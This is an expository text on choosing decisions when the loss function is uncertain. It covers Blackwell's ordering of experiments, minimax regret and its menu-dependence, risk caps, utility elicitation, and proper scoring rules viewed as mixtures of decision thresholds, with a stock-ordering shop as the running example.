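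Suppose tomorrow will be either busy or quiet, and a shop can buy one of two forecasts. One is right 90% of the time in either state and the other 80%. Reversing the better forecast at random 12.5% of the time gives a forecast that is right 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80% of the time. A shop with the better forecast can therefore reproduce the results of any decision rule based on the other, so it can do at least as well whatever its loss function.

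The converse is harder to prove. The tables of probabilities that the agent could produce by garbling experiment E, with one row for each state and one column for each result, form a closed convex set. If the table for experiment F lies outside this set, we can choose a number for each state and result so that multiplying the probabilities by these numbers and adding them up gives a lower total for F than for any table in the set. We can then treat each result of F as an action and the numbers as its losses in each state. If all states are equally likely, an agent that sees F and takes the matching action has a lower expected loss than any procedure based on E can achieve.

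Many pairs of experiments have no such ranking. Suppose busy and quiet days are equally common. One alarm sounds on every busy day and on 40% of quiet days, while another never sounds on a quiet day but misses 40% of busy ones. If failing to prepare for a busy day has a loss of 9 and preparing needlessly has a loss of 1, the best use of the first alarm gives an expected loss of 0.2 and the best use of the second gives 0.5. If the two losses are swapped, the first alarm gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.2. A shop that doesn't know which mistake is worse cannot use Blackwell's theorem to choose between the alarms.

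Le Cam's distance measures how far two experiments are from being interchangeable. Berger and DasGupta (2019), in *Larry Brown’s Contributions to Parametric Inference, Decision Theory and Foundations*, explain that if this distance between two sequences of experiments goes to zero, any pattern of risks attainable in one is nearly attainable in the other. This holds uniformly over all states and all losses within a fixed bound. So an agent can sometimes treat two sources of data as equally good without knowing its loss, even if neither is exactly a garbling of the other.

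The number of states strongly affects how often Blackwell's comparison can rank two alarms. Suppose we describe an alarm by its probability of sounding in each state and draw these probabilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With two states, the probability that one of two random alarms is a garbled version of the other is ⅔. With three states, it is zero, because the garbled versions of an alarm form a two-dimensional region in the three-dimensional cube of possible alarms.

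Procedures that use the same data are also hard to rank, even when not knowing the loss does not matter. Manski and Tetenov study decisions in which the loss takes only two values in each state, as when a doctor must choose between two treatments. The agent then needs to know which action is right in each state, but not how large the loss from a mistake is. One procedure is better for all such losses exactly when its probability of error is no higher in any state and is lower in at least one. If these probabilities were independent and uniform, one of two procedures would have the lower probability in every state half the time with two states, but only once in 512 times with ten. Procedures worth considering usually reduce errors in some states by allowing more in others, so for them the proportion is probably even lower.

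## Minimax regret over a class of losses

If an agent has no probabilities for its candidate losses and no option is best under all of them, it can choose by the worst case. It can take the option with the smallest maximum expected loss or the one with the smallest maximum regret, and these usually differ.

### Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

For an action a and a class of losses,

worst-case loss = max over L of E L(θ, a),

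worst-case regret = max over L of [E L(θ, a) − min over c of E L(θ, c)].

In the stock example, the expected loss is higher with b = 9 than with b = 1 for every order below 100. A shop that minimizes its worst-case loss therefore ignores the possibility that b = 1 and orders 90, which has a regret of 16 if b is 1. The order with the smallest worst-case regret is 77.6, and its regret is 7.64 whether b is 1 or 9.

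Wald's minimax rule used the loss itself. The version with regret goes back to Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) gives Wald most of the credit because, in the problems Wald regarded as typical, the best action in each state has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same.

Savage considered it untenable to minimize worst-case loss instead of worst-case regret, and illustrated why with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing the ladder gives a loss of 1. Using it gives a loss of 10 if it is defective and a gain of 1 if it is sound. Someone who minimizes worst-case loss replaces the ladder regardless of any test result, because if the ladder is defective, any chance of using it raises the expected loss above 1.

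Minimizing worst-case loss can also waste evidence about the loss function. Suppose a customer survey identifies the correct value of b 80% of the time. A shop that minimizes its worst-case loss still orders 90 whatever the survey finds, since any other response raises its expected loss above 45 if b = 9. A shop that minimizes its worst-case regret orders 67.8 if the survey indicates b = 1 and 87.1 if it indicates b = 9, and its largest regret falls from 7.64 to 5.3.

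Unavoidable costs also affect the worst-case loss. If the shop owes a fee of 100 when b = 1 and nothing when b = 9, the order with the smallest worst-case loss drops from 90 to 50. The fee doesn't affect regret, because the shop pays the same fee no matter how much it orders.

Savage discusses a similar example by Hodges and Lehmann. A forecaster sees n tosses of a coin and states a probability q of heads for the next toss. The loss is (1 − q)² if it lands heads and q² if it lands tails. Stating ½ gives a loss of ¼ whatever the coin's bias, and no forecast has a lower expected loss if the coin is fair. The forecaster who minimizes the worst-case loss therefore says ½ even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret subtracts the expected loss that even someone who knew the true probability p would incur, leaving (q − p)². The forecast with the smallest worst-case regret does depend on the tosses.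 After 100 tosses, its largest expected regret is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for always saying ½.

*Fine Control of Conservatism for Robust Optimization by Adjustable Regret* (2021) repeats Savage's criticism that worst-case reward is "ultrapessimistic" because it ignores what the agent could gain in other scenarios. Savage thought this criticism did not apply to regret, which counts a missed opportunity as a loss.

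### Equal regrets and random choices

Between 50 and 90, ordering one more unit raises the regret if b = 1 and lowers it if b = 9. Whenever one regret is larger, the shop can reduce it by moving towards the order that is best under that loss. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

(a − 50)²/100 = (90 − a)²/20, which gives a = 77.6.

If b can take any value from 1 to 9, the answer stays the same, because the largest regret still occurs at b = 1 or b = 9.

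We can check that nothing does better by giving b = 9 a probability of 31%. An order of 77.6 then minimizes the expected regret, which is 7.64. Every other order, and every way of choosing an order at random, must therefore have a regret of at least 7.64 under one of the two losses. With finitely many options and losses, such weights always exist if the agent may randomize, and a minimax-regret choice is also the best choice for someone who averages with them. These weights make the minimum expected regret as large as possible, and they don't express any belief about b.

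Randomizing helps when the agent cannot blend its options. Suppose there are two options and two losses, and each option is best under one loss but has a regret of 1 under the other. Either option alone risks a regret of 1, while choosing by a fair coin toss has an expected regret of ½ under both losses. The shop gains nothing from randomizing because it can order an amount in between. Tossing a coin between ordering 50 and 90 has an expected regret of 8 if b = 1 and 40 if b = 9, while ordering 70 has a regret of 4 if b = 1 and 20 if b = 9.

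Savage saw that minimax regret cannot be defended as a general rule because it can require deciding by coin toss when one choice is clearly better. His example was an even-money bet on whether internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, a person would toss a coin to decide whether to accept, although almost anyone at the time would have thought it a very good bet to wager against obsolescence.

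### The unit of regret

Dividing the b = 9 loss by 9 moves the order at which the two regrets are equal from 77.6 to 67.1. The same change makes the b = 1 loss the larger one at every order, so the order with the smallest worst-case loss moves from 90 to 50. In this example, minimax regret is less sensitive to scale than minimax loss, but it still depends on scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that preferences leave the unit of utility arbitrary, so the shop's preferences cannot determine the scale, as was also true for averaging.

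The shop's "least sensitive" order of 75 came from dividing each regret by the smallest achievable loss, which removes the units. Computer scientists call this criterion the competitive ratio, and Terlizzese derives it from axioms about choice in *Relative Minimax*. It requires a meaningful zero for each loss, which is why adding a fixed rent changed the order from 75 to 77.

Other proposals rescale each loss so that some measure of its spread over the available options comes out the same. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes one method that fixes the gap between the best option and the worst, and another that fixes the gap between the best option and the average one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalizing the variance, on the grounds that this most plausibly gives every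 person or theory an equal say. Applying each method to the shop's expected losses, and then minimizing the worst-case regret, gives these orders:

| What the shop equalizes | Order if it can order 0 to 100 | Order if it can order 50 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst | 64.3 | 70 |
| Gap between best and average | 64.8 | 70 |
| Variance | 64.3 | 70 |

The three methods nearly agree here, but they all depend on which orders the shop counts as options. Nobody would order fewer than 50 units or more than 90 under either loss, yet excluding those orders changes the recommended order by more than five units. When they are included, the disastrous order of zero widens the range of the b = 9 loss, and rescaling then shrinks all of that loss's regrets.

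Equalizing the best-to-worst gap assumes, as it does in averaging, that as much is at stake when b = 1 as when b = 9. This may be fair to two partners who disagree. It makes less sense for a single shopkeeper who wonders whether shortages are serious, because the normalization removes the difference that the shopkeeper is unsure about.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that methods that avoid comparing scales, including variance normalization, can recommend a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory the agent takes seriously. Minimax regret has a similar problem when the agent equalizes best-to-worst gaps separately for each decision. Suppose that on Monday the options have losses (2, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 0.5) under L₁ and L₂. The gap is 10 under L₁ and 1 under L₂, so the first option has a maximum rescaled regret of 0.2, while the other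 two have a maximum of 1. On Tuesday the two losses swap roles, and the options are (0, 2), (1, 0) and (0.5, 10). The agent takes the first option both times, for a total loss of (2, 2), although taking the second both times would have given (1, 1). An agent that used one scale for both days would not make this mistake.

### An unused option can change the choice

Even when losses share a common scale, regret depends on the menu, because the agent measures it from the best available option. Suppose options A and B have losses (0, 6) and (4, 3) under two candidate loss functions. Their maximum regrets are 3 and 4, so minimax regret selects A. Adding option C, with losses (9, 1), lowers the smallest available loss under the second function from 3 to 1. The maximum regrets of A, B and C are then 5, 4 and 9, so minimax regret selects B.

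| Option | Losses | Regrets without C | Regrets with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 6 | 0, 3 | 0, 5 |
| B | 4, 3 | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
| C | 9, 1 | – | 9, 0 |

Without C, the largest regret is 3 for A and 4 for B, so the agent chooses A. Adding C raises A's largest regret to 5 and leaves B's at 4, so the agent switches to B. Randomizing does not remove the effect. The best mixture never includes C, but adding C lowers its probability of A from 4/7 to 2/7.

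The shop has the same problem. If its shelves hold only 80 units, the order with the smallest worst-case regret falls from 77.6 to 75, even though 77.6 units would fit. With the limit, the best possible order when b = 9 is 80, so smaller orders have less regret in that case than they did without it.

Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage illustrated it with a customer who is about to buy chicken or ham, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks for duck. Savage agreed that a rule with this property cannot identify the best option, but replied that nobody had said it could. He regarded minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who cannot say what is best. A ranking that does not depend on the menu and also satisfies the sure-thing principle practically amounts to assigning probabilities. Worst-case loss ranks B ahead of A whether or not C is available, but it violates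 the sure-thing principle, since the fee of 100 changed the ranking even though it applied equally to every order.

Savage also thought the behaviour natural in a group. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. In the example above, the person with loss L₂ gives up 3 by accepting A when B is the only alternative, but 5 when C is also available, and so has a stronger complaint against A.

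This defence works if the aim is to limit how far the agent falls short of what it could have had, since C changes that. But it gives an agent with a single unknown loss no reason to think that C has made A worse than B. A supplier who would rather sell B can also manipulate such an agent by adding C to the catalogue, knowing that nobody will buy it. Normalizing the losses does not help either. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, any normalization that leads to efficient outcomes either violates independence of irrelevant alternatives or lets one utility function dictate the result.

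### Capping one risk and minimizing another

People who cannot compare two losses may still be able to say how much of one they would tolerate. In *Controlling Risks under Different Loss Functions*, Kempthorne (1988) studied two statisticians who must agree on one procedure although their losses, priors or both differ. In one version, they minimize the first statistician's expected risk while keeping the second's at or below a cap K. Kempthorne restricted K to the range from the lowest risk the second statistician could achieve to the second's risk under the procedure the first would choose alone. A lower cap would be impossible to meet, and a higher one would have no effect.

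Suppose one partner in the shop thinks b = 1 and the other thinks b = 9. The cap on the second partner's expected loss can be anything from 45 to 125. With a cap of 50, they must order at least 80, so they order exactly 80, and the first partner expects a loss of 34.

Choosing a cap turns out to be another way of choosing weights. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two expected risks, and suppose a procedure δ minimizes

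λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂

for some λ above 0. No procedure can have a lower r₁ without a higher r₂, since its weighted sum would then be lower than δ's. So δ also solves the capped problem with K = r₂(δ).

The converse requires randomization. Suppose δ solves the problem with cap K. With randomization, the achievable pairs (r₁, r₂) form a convex set, because mixing two procedures can produce any point on the line segment between their pairs. The pairs with a lower r₁ than δ and an r₂ of at most K form another convex set. No procedure achieves a pair in this second set, so a straight line separates the two sets. The second set extends without limit towards lower risks, so neither coefficient of the line can be negative. Scaled to add up to 1, the coefficients are λ and 1 − λ, and δ minimizes λr₁ + (1 − λ)r₂. If some procedure has an r₂ strictly below K, then λ is positive.

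With a cap of 50 on the second partner's expected loss, the implied weight on b = 9 is 37.5%, and raising the cap slightly would lower the first partner's expected loss by 0.6 times the increase. A cap of 45.5 implies a weight of 70% and an order of 86.8. Minimax regret corresponds to a cap of 52.6, the sum of the second partner's best expected loss of 45 and the shared regret of 7.64.

Without randomization, a cap on one loss can select an option that is not optimal under any weights. Suppose the options have losses (0, 6), (4, 4) and (9, 1), and the cap on the second loss is 4. The best single option is (4, 4). But taking the first option with probability 60% and the third with probability 40% also meets the cap in expectation, and it lowers the expected first loss to 3.6.

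Kempthorne also treats problems that combine a Bayes risk under one loss with a maximum risk under another. For example, the partners could minimize the expected loss with b = 1 and require that the loss with b = 9 not exceed 180 at any level of demand. With b = 9, the loss from a small order a is largest when demand is 100, where it equals 9(100 − a), so they would again order 80.

A cap on the second loss needs no common unit, so it is convenient when that loss has a natural limit, such as a legal limit or the size of an overdraft. But the cap still implies an exchange rate between the two losses, and the partners in the shop should work it out before they commit to a cap. They may find that tightening the cap from 50 to 45.5 has nearly doubled the weight on b = 9, though no one argued for that.

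### When the worst case is tolerable

Savage could not say exactly when to accept the minimax-regret choice, but he thought it reasonable, roughly, when its largest regret is small compared with the losses that other serious options might bring. Someone who makes that choice can answer a rival who confidently recommends another option by pointing out that the possible regret is limited and tolerable. Savage would sometimes stand by the choice even if his own rough probabilities favoured the rival's option, because he did not trust those probabilities enough to act on them.

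Easily obtained data often reduce the worst-case regret to an acceptable level, even when they don't settle the disagreement. Savage imagines that Peter is certain 55% of voters supported a proposal, while Paul is certain only 45% did, so no sample can change either man's mind. They must bet jointly on which side won after seeing a sample of 1,001 ballots. Betting on the majority in the sample lowers the worst-case regret from 0.5 to about 0.0008.

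The same can happen when people disagree about the loss. A forecast that narrows demand to a range of ten units lowers the shop's minimax regret from 7.64 to 0.76, although it contains no information about b.

The worst-case regret also depends on how extreme the class is. If the shop also allows b = 99, its order rises from 77.6 to 92.9 and its largest regret from 7.64 to 18.4, however improbable that value is. Savage called the group version of the rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion's influence does not depend on how many people hold it. He also warned that members might misreport their views. If the partner with b = 9 claims that b is 99, the order again rises to 92.9. That partner's true regret falls from 7.64 to 0.43, and the other partner's rises to 18.4.

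Savage discusses a manufacturer of paper napkins who cannot write down a loss function because nobody knows how the public will react to poor quality. He treats the public's reaction as part of the unknown state, but guarding against every possible reaction would drive the manufacturer out of business. Savage therefore advises using personal probabilities for the public's reaction and saving the minimax rule for the quality of the napkins, which sampling can reveal. A shop could likewise average over the parts of its loss for which it has reasonable probabilities and use minimax regret only for the rest.

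### Utilities known only through answers

If the worst-case regret is too large, the agent can narrow the class by asking questions. In *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, Armbruster and Delage consider every utility function that fits what someone has revealed, such as a preference for some gambles over others or an aversion to risk.

Suppose the possible prizes are 0, 50 and 100 euros, and set the utility of 0 to 0 and of 100 to 1. Only the utility of 50, v, is unknown. A client who prefers a sure 50 to a 70% chance of 100, and a 95% chance of 100 to a sure 50, has a v between 0.7 and 0.95. With more prizes there are more unknowns, but each recorded preference still gives a linear inequality, as does the requirement that each extra euro be worth no more than the one before. Finding the least favourable utility function for a given option is therefore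 a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large.

The choice of criterion can still change the decision. Suppose the client must choose between a sure 50 euros and an 80% chance of 100. The gamble has the better worst-case utility, because its utility is 0.8 and the sure payment's could be as low as 0.7. But the gamble's regret can reach 0.15 and the sure payment's only 0.1, so the sure payment is the minimax-regret choice. Armbruster and Delage also rank options by their worst-case certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the client would find just as good. The sure payment wins on this ranking too, because a risk-averse client with v = 0.95 would value the gamble at no more than 42 euros. Certainty equivalents are in euros, so this ranking doesn't depend on how utility is scaled, but it can only be used when the consequences are money or something like it.

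Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use minimax regret for software that chooses products for its users. They acknowledge that regret depends on which options are available and that many consider the criterion too cautious, but reply that bounds on a new user's utility are much easier to obtain than a sensible prior. A decision's worst-case regret is also an upper bound on its expected regret under any probability distribution over the class. Some clients who buy through such systems want a guarantee, rather than just a high probability, that they have not missed a better deal.

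Computing the minimax choice directly would mean comparing every product with every rival under every possible utility function. Boutilier and colleagues instead build a short list of rivals. The program finds the best choice against the rivals on the list, then searches for the rival and utility function that give that choice the most regret. If this regret is larger than the choice's maximum regret against the list, the program adds the new rival and repeats. Otherwise, the choice is optimal.

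For the shop, the list might start with an order of 50 and b = 1, to which the best reply is to order 50. The search then finds an order of 90 with b = 9, which gives a regret of 80. The best order against both is 77.6, and no further search can find a regret above 7.64. At each stage, the regret against the list is a lower bound on the minimax regret and the regret from the search is an upper bound, so the procedure can stop early with a known margin of error.

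Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on a car-rental problem with about 62 billion possible configurations. They assumed utility is a sum of terms that each depend on at most five features, which left 435 numbers to bound. The program needed only 63 rivals and took 15 seconds.

They then simulated 45 users whose true utilities lay within the bounds. Each question asked whether one of the unknown numbers was above the middle of its range. One of the most effective strategies considered only the numbers that determine the value of the current choice or its strongest rival, and asked about the one with the widest remaining range. The worst-case regret started at about 18% of the best achievable utility, fell below 2% after 80 questions and was almost zero within 160. Exact computation took 83 seconds per question, but a five-second limit produced questions that were virtually as good.

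Asking about a value away from the middle of the range can reduce worst-case regret more. If the shop asks whether b is above 5, the midpoint, its worst-case regret falls from 7.64 to 0.42 if the answer is yes, but only to 4.47 if it is no. Asking whether b is above 2.8 reduces it to 1.9 with either answer.

The simulated users always answered accurately, but real clients do not, as the restaurant chain showed when it moved its limit from 10% to 20%. A wrong answer can remove the true loss from the class, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Eighty questions is also far more than most people would answer to rent a car. Boutilier and colleagues chose such a large problem partly to test the computation, and they consider that many questions more reasonable when the stakes are high.

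## Proper scoring rules as mixtures of decision problems

A weather service publishes a probability of rain for farmers, builders and picnickers to act on, but it cannot ask each of them which mistakes would be serious. To judge its forecasts, it needs a scoring rule, which is a penalty that depends on the stated probability and on whether it rained. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability minimises the expected penalty. Any proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses of imaginary users, so choosing a scoring rule means averaging over a class of losses with particular weights.

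Some natural-looking penalties are improper. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, gives the example of drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Under absolute error, someone who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total penalty of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while someone who correctly gives each colour a probability of ⅓ has a penalty of 4/3.

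### Users with a threshold

Suppose a shop must decide whether to prepare for a busy day. Preparing needlessly has a loss of 1 and failing to prepare for a busy day has a loss of 9. If p is the probability of a busy day, preparing has an expected loss of 1 − p and not preparing has one of 9p. So the shop should prepare if p is above 0.1. In general, if a needless action costs u and a missed event costs v, the user should act when p exceeds

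c = u / (u + v).

Dividing both losses by u + v leaves a loss of c for a needless action and 1 − c for a missed event. The sum u + v measures the stakes but does not affect what the user does.

Every choice between two actions, each better in one of the two states, reduces to this form. In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 1 if she takes an umbrella and it rains, 2 if she takes it and it stays dry, 4 if she leaves it at home and it rains, and nothing if she leaves it at home and it stays dry. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so we can subtract 1 from both losses in that state. She then loses 2 if she takes the umbrella on a dry day and 3 if she leaves it at home on a rainy one, which gives a threshold of 0.4 and stakes of 5.

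A user with more than two actions has several thresholds. Suppose the shop can call in no extra staff, one person or two, with losses of 0, 1 and 3 on a quiet day and 12, 3 and 0 on a busy one. It should call in the first person if p is above 0.1 and the second if p is above 0.4. Its losses equal the combined losses of two users, one with a threshold of 0.1 and stakes of 10, the other with a threshold of 0.4 and stakes of 5.

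The stock problem has the same structure. The shop should stock a 70th unit if the probability of selling it exceeds 1/(1 + b), which is 0.5 when b = 1 and 0.1 when b = 9. The shop therefore can't determine the threshold without knowing b. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves the general version of this link between quantile forecasts and probability forecasts.

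### Every proper score is a mixture

A truthful forecast is best for every threshold, because the user then acts exactly when acting has the lower expected loss. Adding up the losses of many users preserves this property, so any such sum is a proper score. Let m(c) be the weight on users with threshold c. If the event happens, the users who suffer are those with thresholds above p, who did not act. If it does not happen, they are those with thresholds below p, who did. The two penalties are

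s₁(p) = ∫ (1 − c) m(c) dc, for c from p to 1, if the event happens,

s₀(p) = ∫ c m(c) dc, for c from 0 to p, if it does not.

The converse takes only a little calculus if the score is smooth and a forecast that is certain and correct has no penalty. When the true probability is q, the expected penalty of reporting p is q s₁(p) + (1 − q) s₀(p). A proper score has its minimum at p = q, so the slope there is zero:

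q s₁′(q) + (1 − q) s₀′(q) = 0.

It follows that s₀′(q)/q equals −s₁′(q)/(1 − q), and we call this common value m(q). Then s₀′(q) = q m(q) and s₁′(q) = −(1 − q) m(q), and integrating gives the two formulas above. When the true probability is q, the slope of the expected penalty at any other forecast p is (p − q) m(p). If m were negative somewhere, a forecaster could lower the expected penalty by moving away from the truth, so the weights cannot be negative.

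In *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), Schervish proved a general version that also covers scores with jumps. Savage had shown in 1971 that G(q), the smallest expected penalty when the true probability is q, determines a proper score. The weight m(q) is −G″(q), so a score puts most weight where G bends most sharply.

Integrating the slope from q to p gives the regret of reporting p when the truth is q:

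regret = ∫ |c − q| m(c) dc, for c between q and p.

A wrong forecast harms only users whose thresholds lie between the forecast and the true probability. If the forecast is 20% and the true chance of rain is 30%, users with thresholds of 10% or 50% are no worse off.

### The users behind the Brier and logarithmic scores

Setting m(c) = 2 gives s₁(p) = (1 − p)² and s₀(p) = p². This is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 or 0. Setting m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)) gives s₁(p) = −ln p and s₀(p) = −ln(1 − p), which is the logarithmic score, or log loss. Levinstein also gives the weights for the spherical score, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the vector (p, 1 − p) and subtracts the result from 1.

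| Score | Weight at c = 0.5 | Weight at c = 0.1 | Weight at c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Levinstein interprets m(c) as the probability density of facing a decision with threshold c, multiplied by the expected stakes of such a decision. Only the product matters, as with priors and losses. The Brier score suits someone who will be offered a bet that pays $2 if the event happens, at a price drawn uniformly from $0 to $2. The logarithmic score suits people who often face thresholds near 0 or 1, or who have a lot at stake when they do. No set of users with limited stakes fits the logarithmic score exactly, because its weights add up to infinity.

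The decisions a person faces rarely match the mixture implied by any standard score. Levinstein considers the probability that his house will burn down within a year. Whether it is 1% or 0.01% affects how much insurance he should buy, so the logarithmic score is roughly right in that range. But the logarithmic score also distinguishes one in a million from one in ten million, and he would act the same in either case. For rain he prefers the spherical score, since few of his plans depend on whether the chance is above or below 5%.

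A forecaster who knows roughly where users' thresholds lie can build a score that gives those thresholds more weight, instead of using a standard score. Otherwise, the Brier score is reasonable if extreme probabilities rarely affect decisions, and the logarithmic score is better if users need to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

### When the score changes the ranking

A forecaster who always reports the true probability ranks first under every proper score, because that forecaster has the lowest expected loss for every threshold and therefore under every mixture of thresholds. If two forecasters both make perfect use of their information and one knows everything the other knows, the better-informed forecaster does at least as well under every proper score, because they could always copy the other's forecast.

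Forecasters who make different errors may have no such ranking. Suppose half of all days are calm, with a 2% chance of a storm, and half are unsettled, with a 50% chance. Ann is right about unsettled days but forecasts 0.1% on calm ones. Bob is right about calm days but forecasts 40% on unsettled ones.

| Forecaster | Calm days (truth 2%) | Unsettled days (truth 50%) | Excess Brier score | Excess log loss |
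|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.021 |
| Bob | 2% | 40% | 0.0050 | 0.010 |

The excess is a forecaster's average penalty minus that of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. Ann does better under the Brier score and Bob under the logarithmic score. A harbour that loses 1 by closing needlessly and 99 by staying open in a storm has a threshold of 1%. It should close every day, but if it relies on Ann's forecasts it stays open on calm days and has a regret of 1 each time. A café whose corresponding losses are 9 and 11 has a threshold of 45%, and if it relies on Bob's forecasts it has a regret of 1 on each unsettled day. A shop with a threshold of 10% makes the same decisions with either forecaster.

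Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows how easily such reversals occur. He proves that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way in a large enough sample if one forecaster has all the other's information, both models have the right form, and both forecasters know their models' parameters without error. For each condition, he then constructs a reversal in which only that condition fails.

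Most of his examples concern forecasts of an average, where the imaginary user decides whether to pay a fixed price for an uncertain return. In one, a forecaster sees frequent shocks of moderate size, while another sees only a rare crisis that lowers the outcome by 5. Both use their information perfectly. The crisis forecaster does better under losses that put more weight on decisions about very low outcomes, and the other does better when high outcomes get more weight. In another, both forecasters estimate their models from 36 months of data. A model with five lags has the right form and does better under squared error, but a model with two lags has fewer parameters to estimate and does better under more lopsided losses.

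The choice of score also matters when fitting a model of the wrong form. Suppose y equals x² plus noise, x has a mean and variance of 1, and an analyst fits a straight line. Under squared error, the best line has a slope of 2. Under two other losses that Patton considers, the best slopes are 1 and 4. The mean is the best forecast under all three losses, so an analyst fitting a model of the right form would have found the true curve with any of them.

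Patton concludes that people who request forecasts should announce the exact loss function they will use, since naming the quantity to forecast is not enough. Ehm and colleagues call this a very valid point, but note that the advice is often impossible to follow. A national weather centre serves many users, and some of them keep their costs secret.

### Murphy diagrams

When the loss function is unknown, one can plot a curve for each forecaster showing a user's average loss at every threshold c, instead of choosing weights. Ehm and colleagues call this plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar charts in 1977. If one curve is never above the other, that forecaster is at least as good under every proper score. If the curves cross, different users should prefer different forecasters. The area under a curve is half the Brier score, so comparing Brier scores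 compares only the areas and ignores where the curves cross.

For a finite record, it is enough to compare the curves at the probabilities the forecasters stated and just below them. Between two neighbouring stated probabilities, no user changes action, so the difference between the curves is a straight line.

Ehm and colleagues apply the method to artificial data on ten forecasters who each give probabilities for 21 events. Forecaster 3 is at least as good as forecasters 6 and 8 at every threshold, and forecaster 5 is at least as good as forecaster 10. No other pair has a ranking that holds for every user. Forecaster 3 has the lowest loss over a wide range of thresholds, but forecaster 9 is best between 2% and 4%.

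They also compare two sets of forecasts of American recessions over 186 quarters. A survey of professional forecasters had a lower average loss at every threshold than a statistical model based on interest rates, but the 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at small thresholds. The evidence is therefore strongest for users to whom a missed recession is much worse than a false alarm. The bands apply to one threshold at a time, so someone who scans the whole diagram for a significant difference will find one by chance more than 5% of the time.

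For forecasts of inflation, the same professional survey did better than a survey of consumers at low thresholds and worse at high ones. Ehm and colleagues suggest that this may be because consumers' expectations were closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. The confidence bands included zero at every threshold. Patton, with slightly more data, also found that the ranking depended on the loss function and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

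Other researchers have extended the diagrams to financial risk. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) covers expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *Forecasting and Backtesting Gradient Allocations of Expected Shortfall* (2024) covers how much each investment contributes to expected shortfall.

### A guarantee from low log loss

A forecaster who does nearly as well as the true probabilities under the logarithmic score can guarantee low regret to every user whose losses lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds for any number of outcomes and actions. Let qᵢ be the true probability of outcome i and pᵢ the forecast, and let

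d = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|.

Switching from p to q moves a total probability of d/2 from some outcomes to others, so it changes the expected loss of any action by at most d/2. By the same steps as in the additive bound for small errors in the loss, a user who trusts the forecast has a regret of at most twice that, or d. The excess log loss is Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Pinsker's inequality states that this excess is at least d²/2, and combining the two results gives

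regret ≤ √(2 × excess log loss).

An excess of 0.005 thus means a regret of at most 0.1. The same bound holds for averages over many forecasts, because the average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

The bound is sometimes almost exact. Suppose a user loses 1 for a wrong guess about rain and nothing for a right one. The true chance of rain is 55%, but the forecast is just under 50%, so the user guesses that it won't rain. The excess log loss is 0.005 and the regret is 0.1.

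The excess is relative to the true probabilities, which nobody observes. Doing as well as some benchmark is not enough, so *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) measures regret under all bounded scoring rules at once. The bound also grows with the range of the losses. For the shop that can lose 9 on a busy day, an excess of 0.005 guarantees only that its regret is at most 0.9.

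For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score gives a guarantee at least as tight as the logarithmic score's. Its excess is (p − q)² and d is 2|p − q|, so the regret is at most twice the square root of the excess Brier score. The logarithmic score is better when there are many outcomes. Suppose demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 100, but the forecast spreads the probability evenly over 1 to 50. The forecast is completely wrong and its log loss is infinite, but the squared errors in its probabilities sum to only 0.04.

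### How universal log loss is

Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that the excess loss under many scores for yes-or-no events is at most a constant times the excess log loss. Any constant above m(½)/2 will do. The score must be strictly proper, which means that only the true probability minimises the expected penalty. Its penalty for each outcome must be smooth and convex in the forecast, and a correct forecast made with certainty must incur no penalty. The penalties must also satisfy a technical condition on their behaviour as the forecast nears 0 or 1.

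The mixture representation gives a short proof. If the penalties are convex, c m(c) never falls as c rises, and (1 − c) m(c) never rises. Both equal m(½)/2 at c = ½. So c m(c) is at most m(½)/2 below one half, and (1 − c) m(c) is at most m(½)/2 above it. In either case,

m(c) ≤ (m(½)/2) × 1/(c(1 − c)),

which means that no threshold has more than m(½)/2 times its weight in the logarithmic score. Since regret is an integral of these weights, it obeys the same limit.

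The convexity requirement excludes some commonly used scores, including the boosting loss, which Painsky and Wornell list alongside the Brier and logarithmic scores. The boosting loss has weights 1/(c(1 − c))^1.5. The ratio of these to the logarithmic weights grows without bound as c approaches 0 or 1, so a low log loss does not guarantee a low boosting loss.

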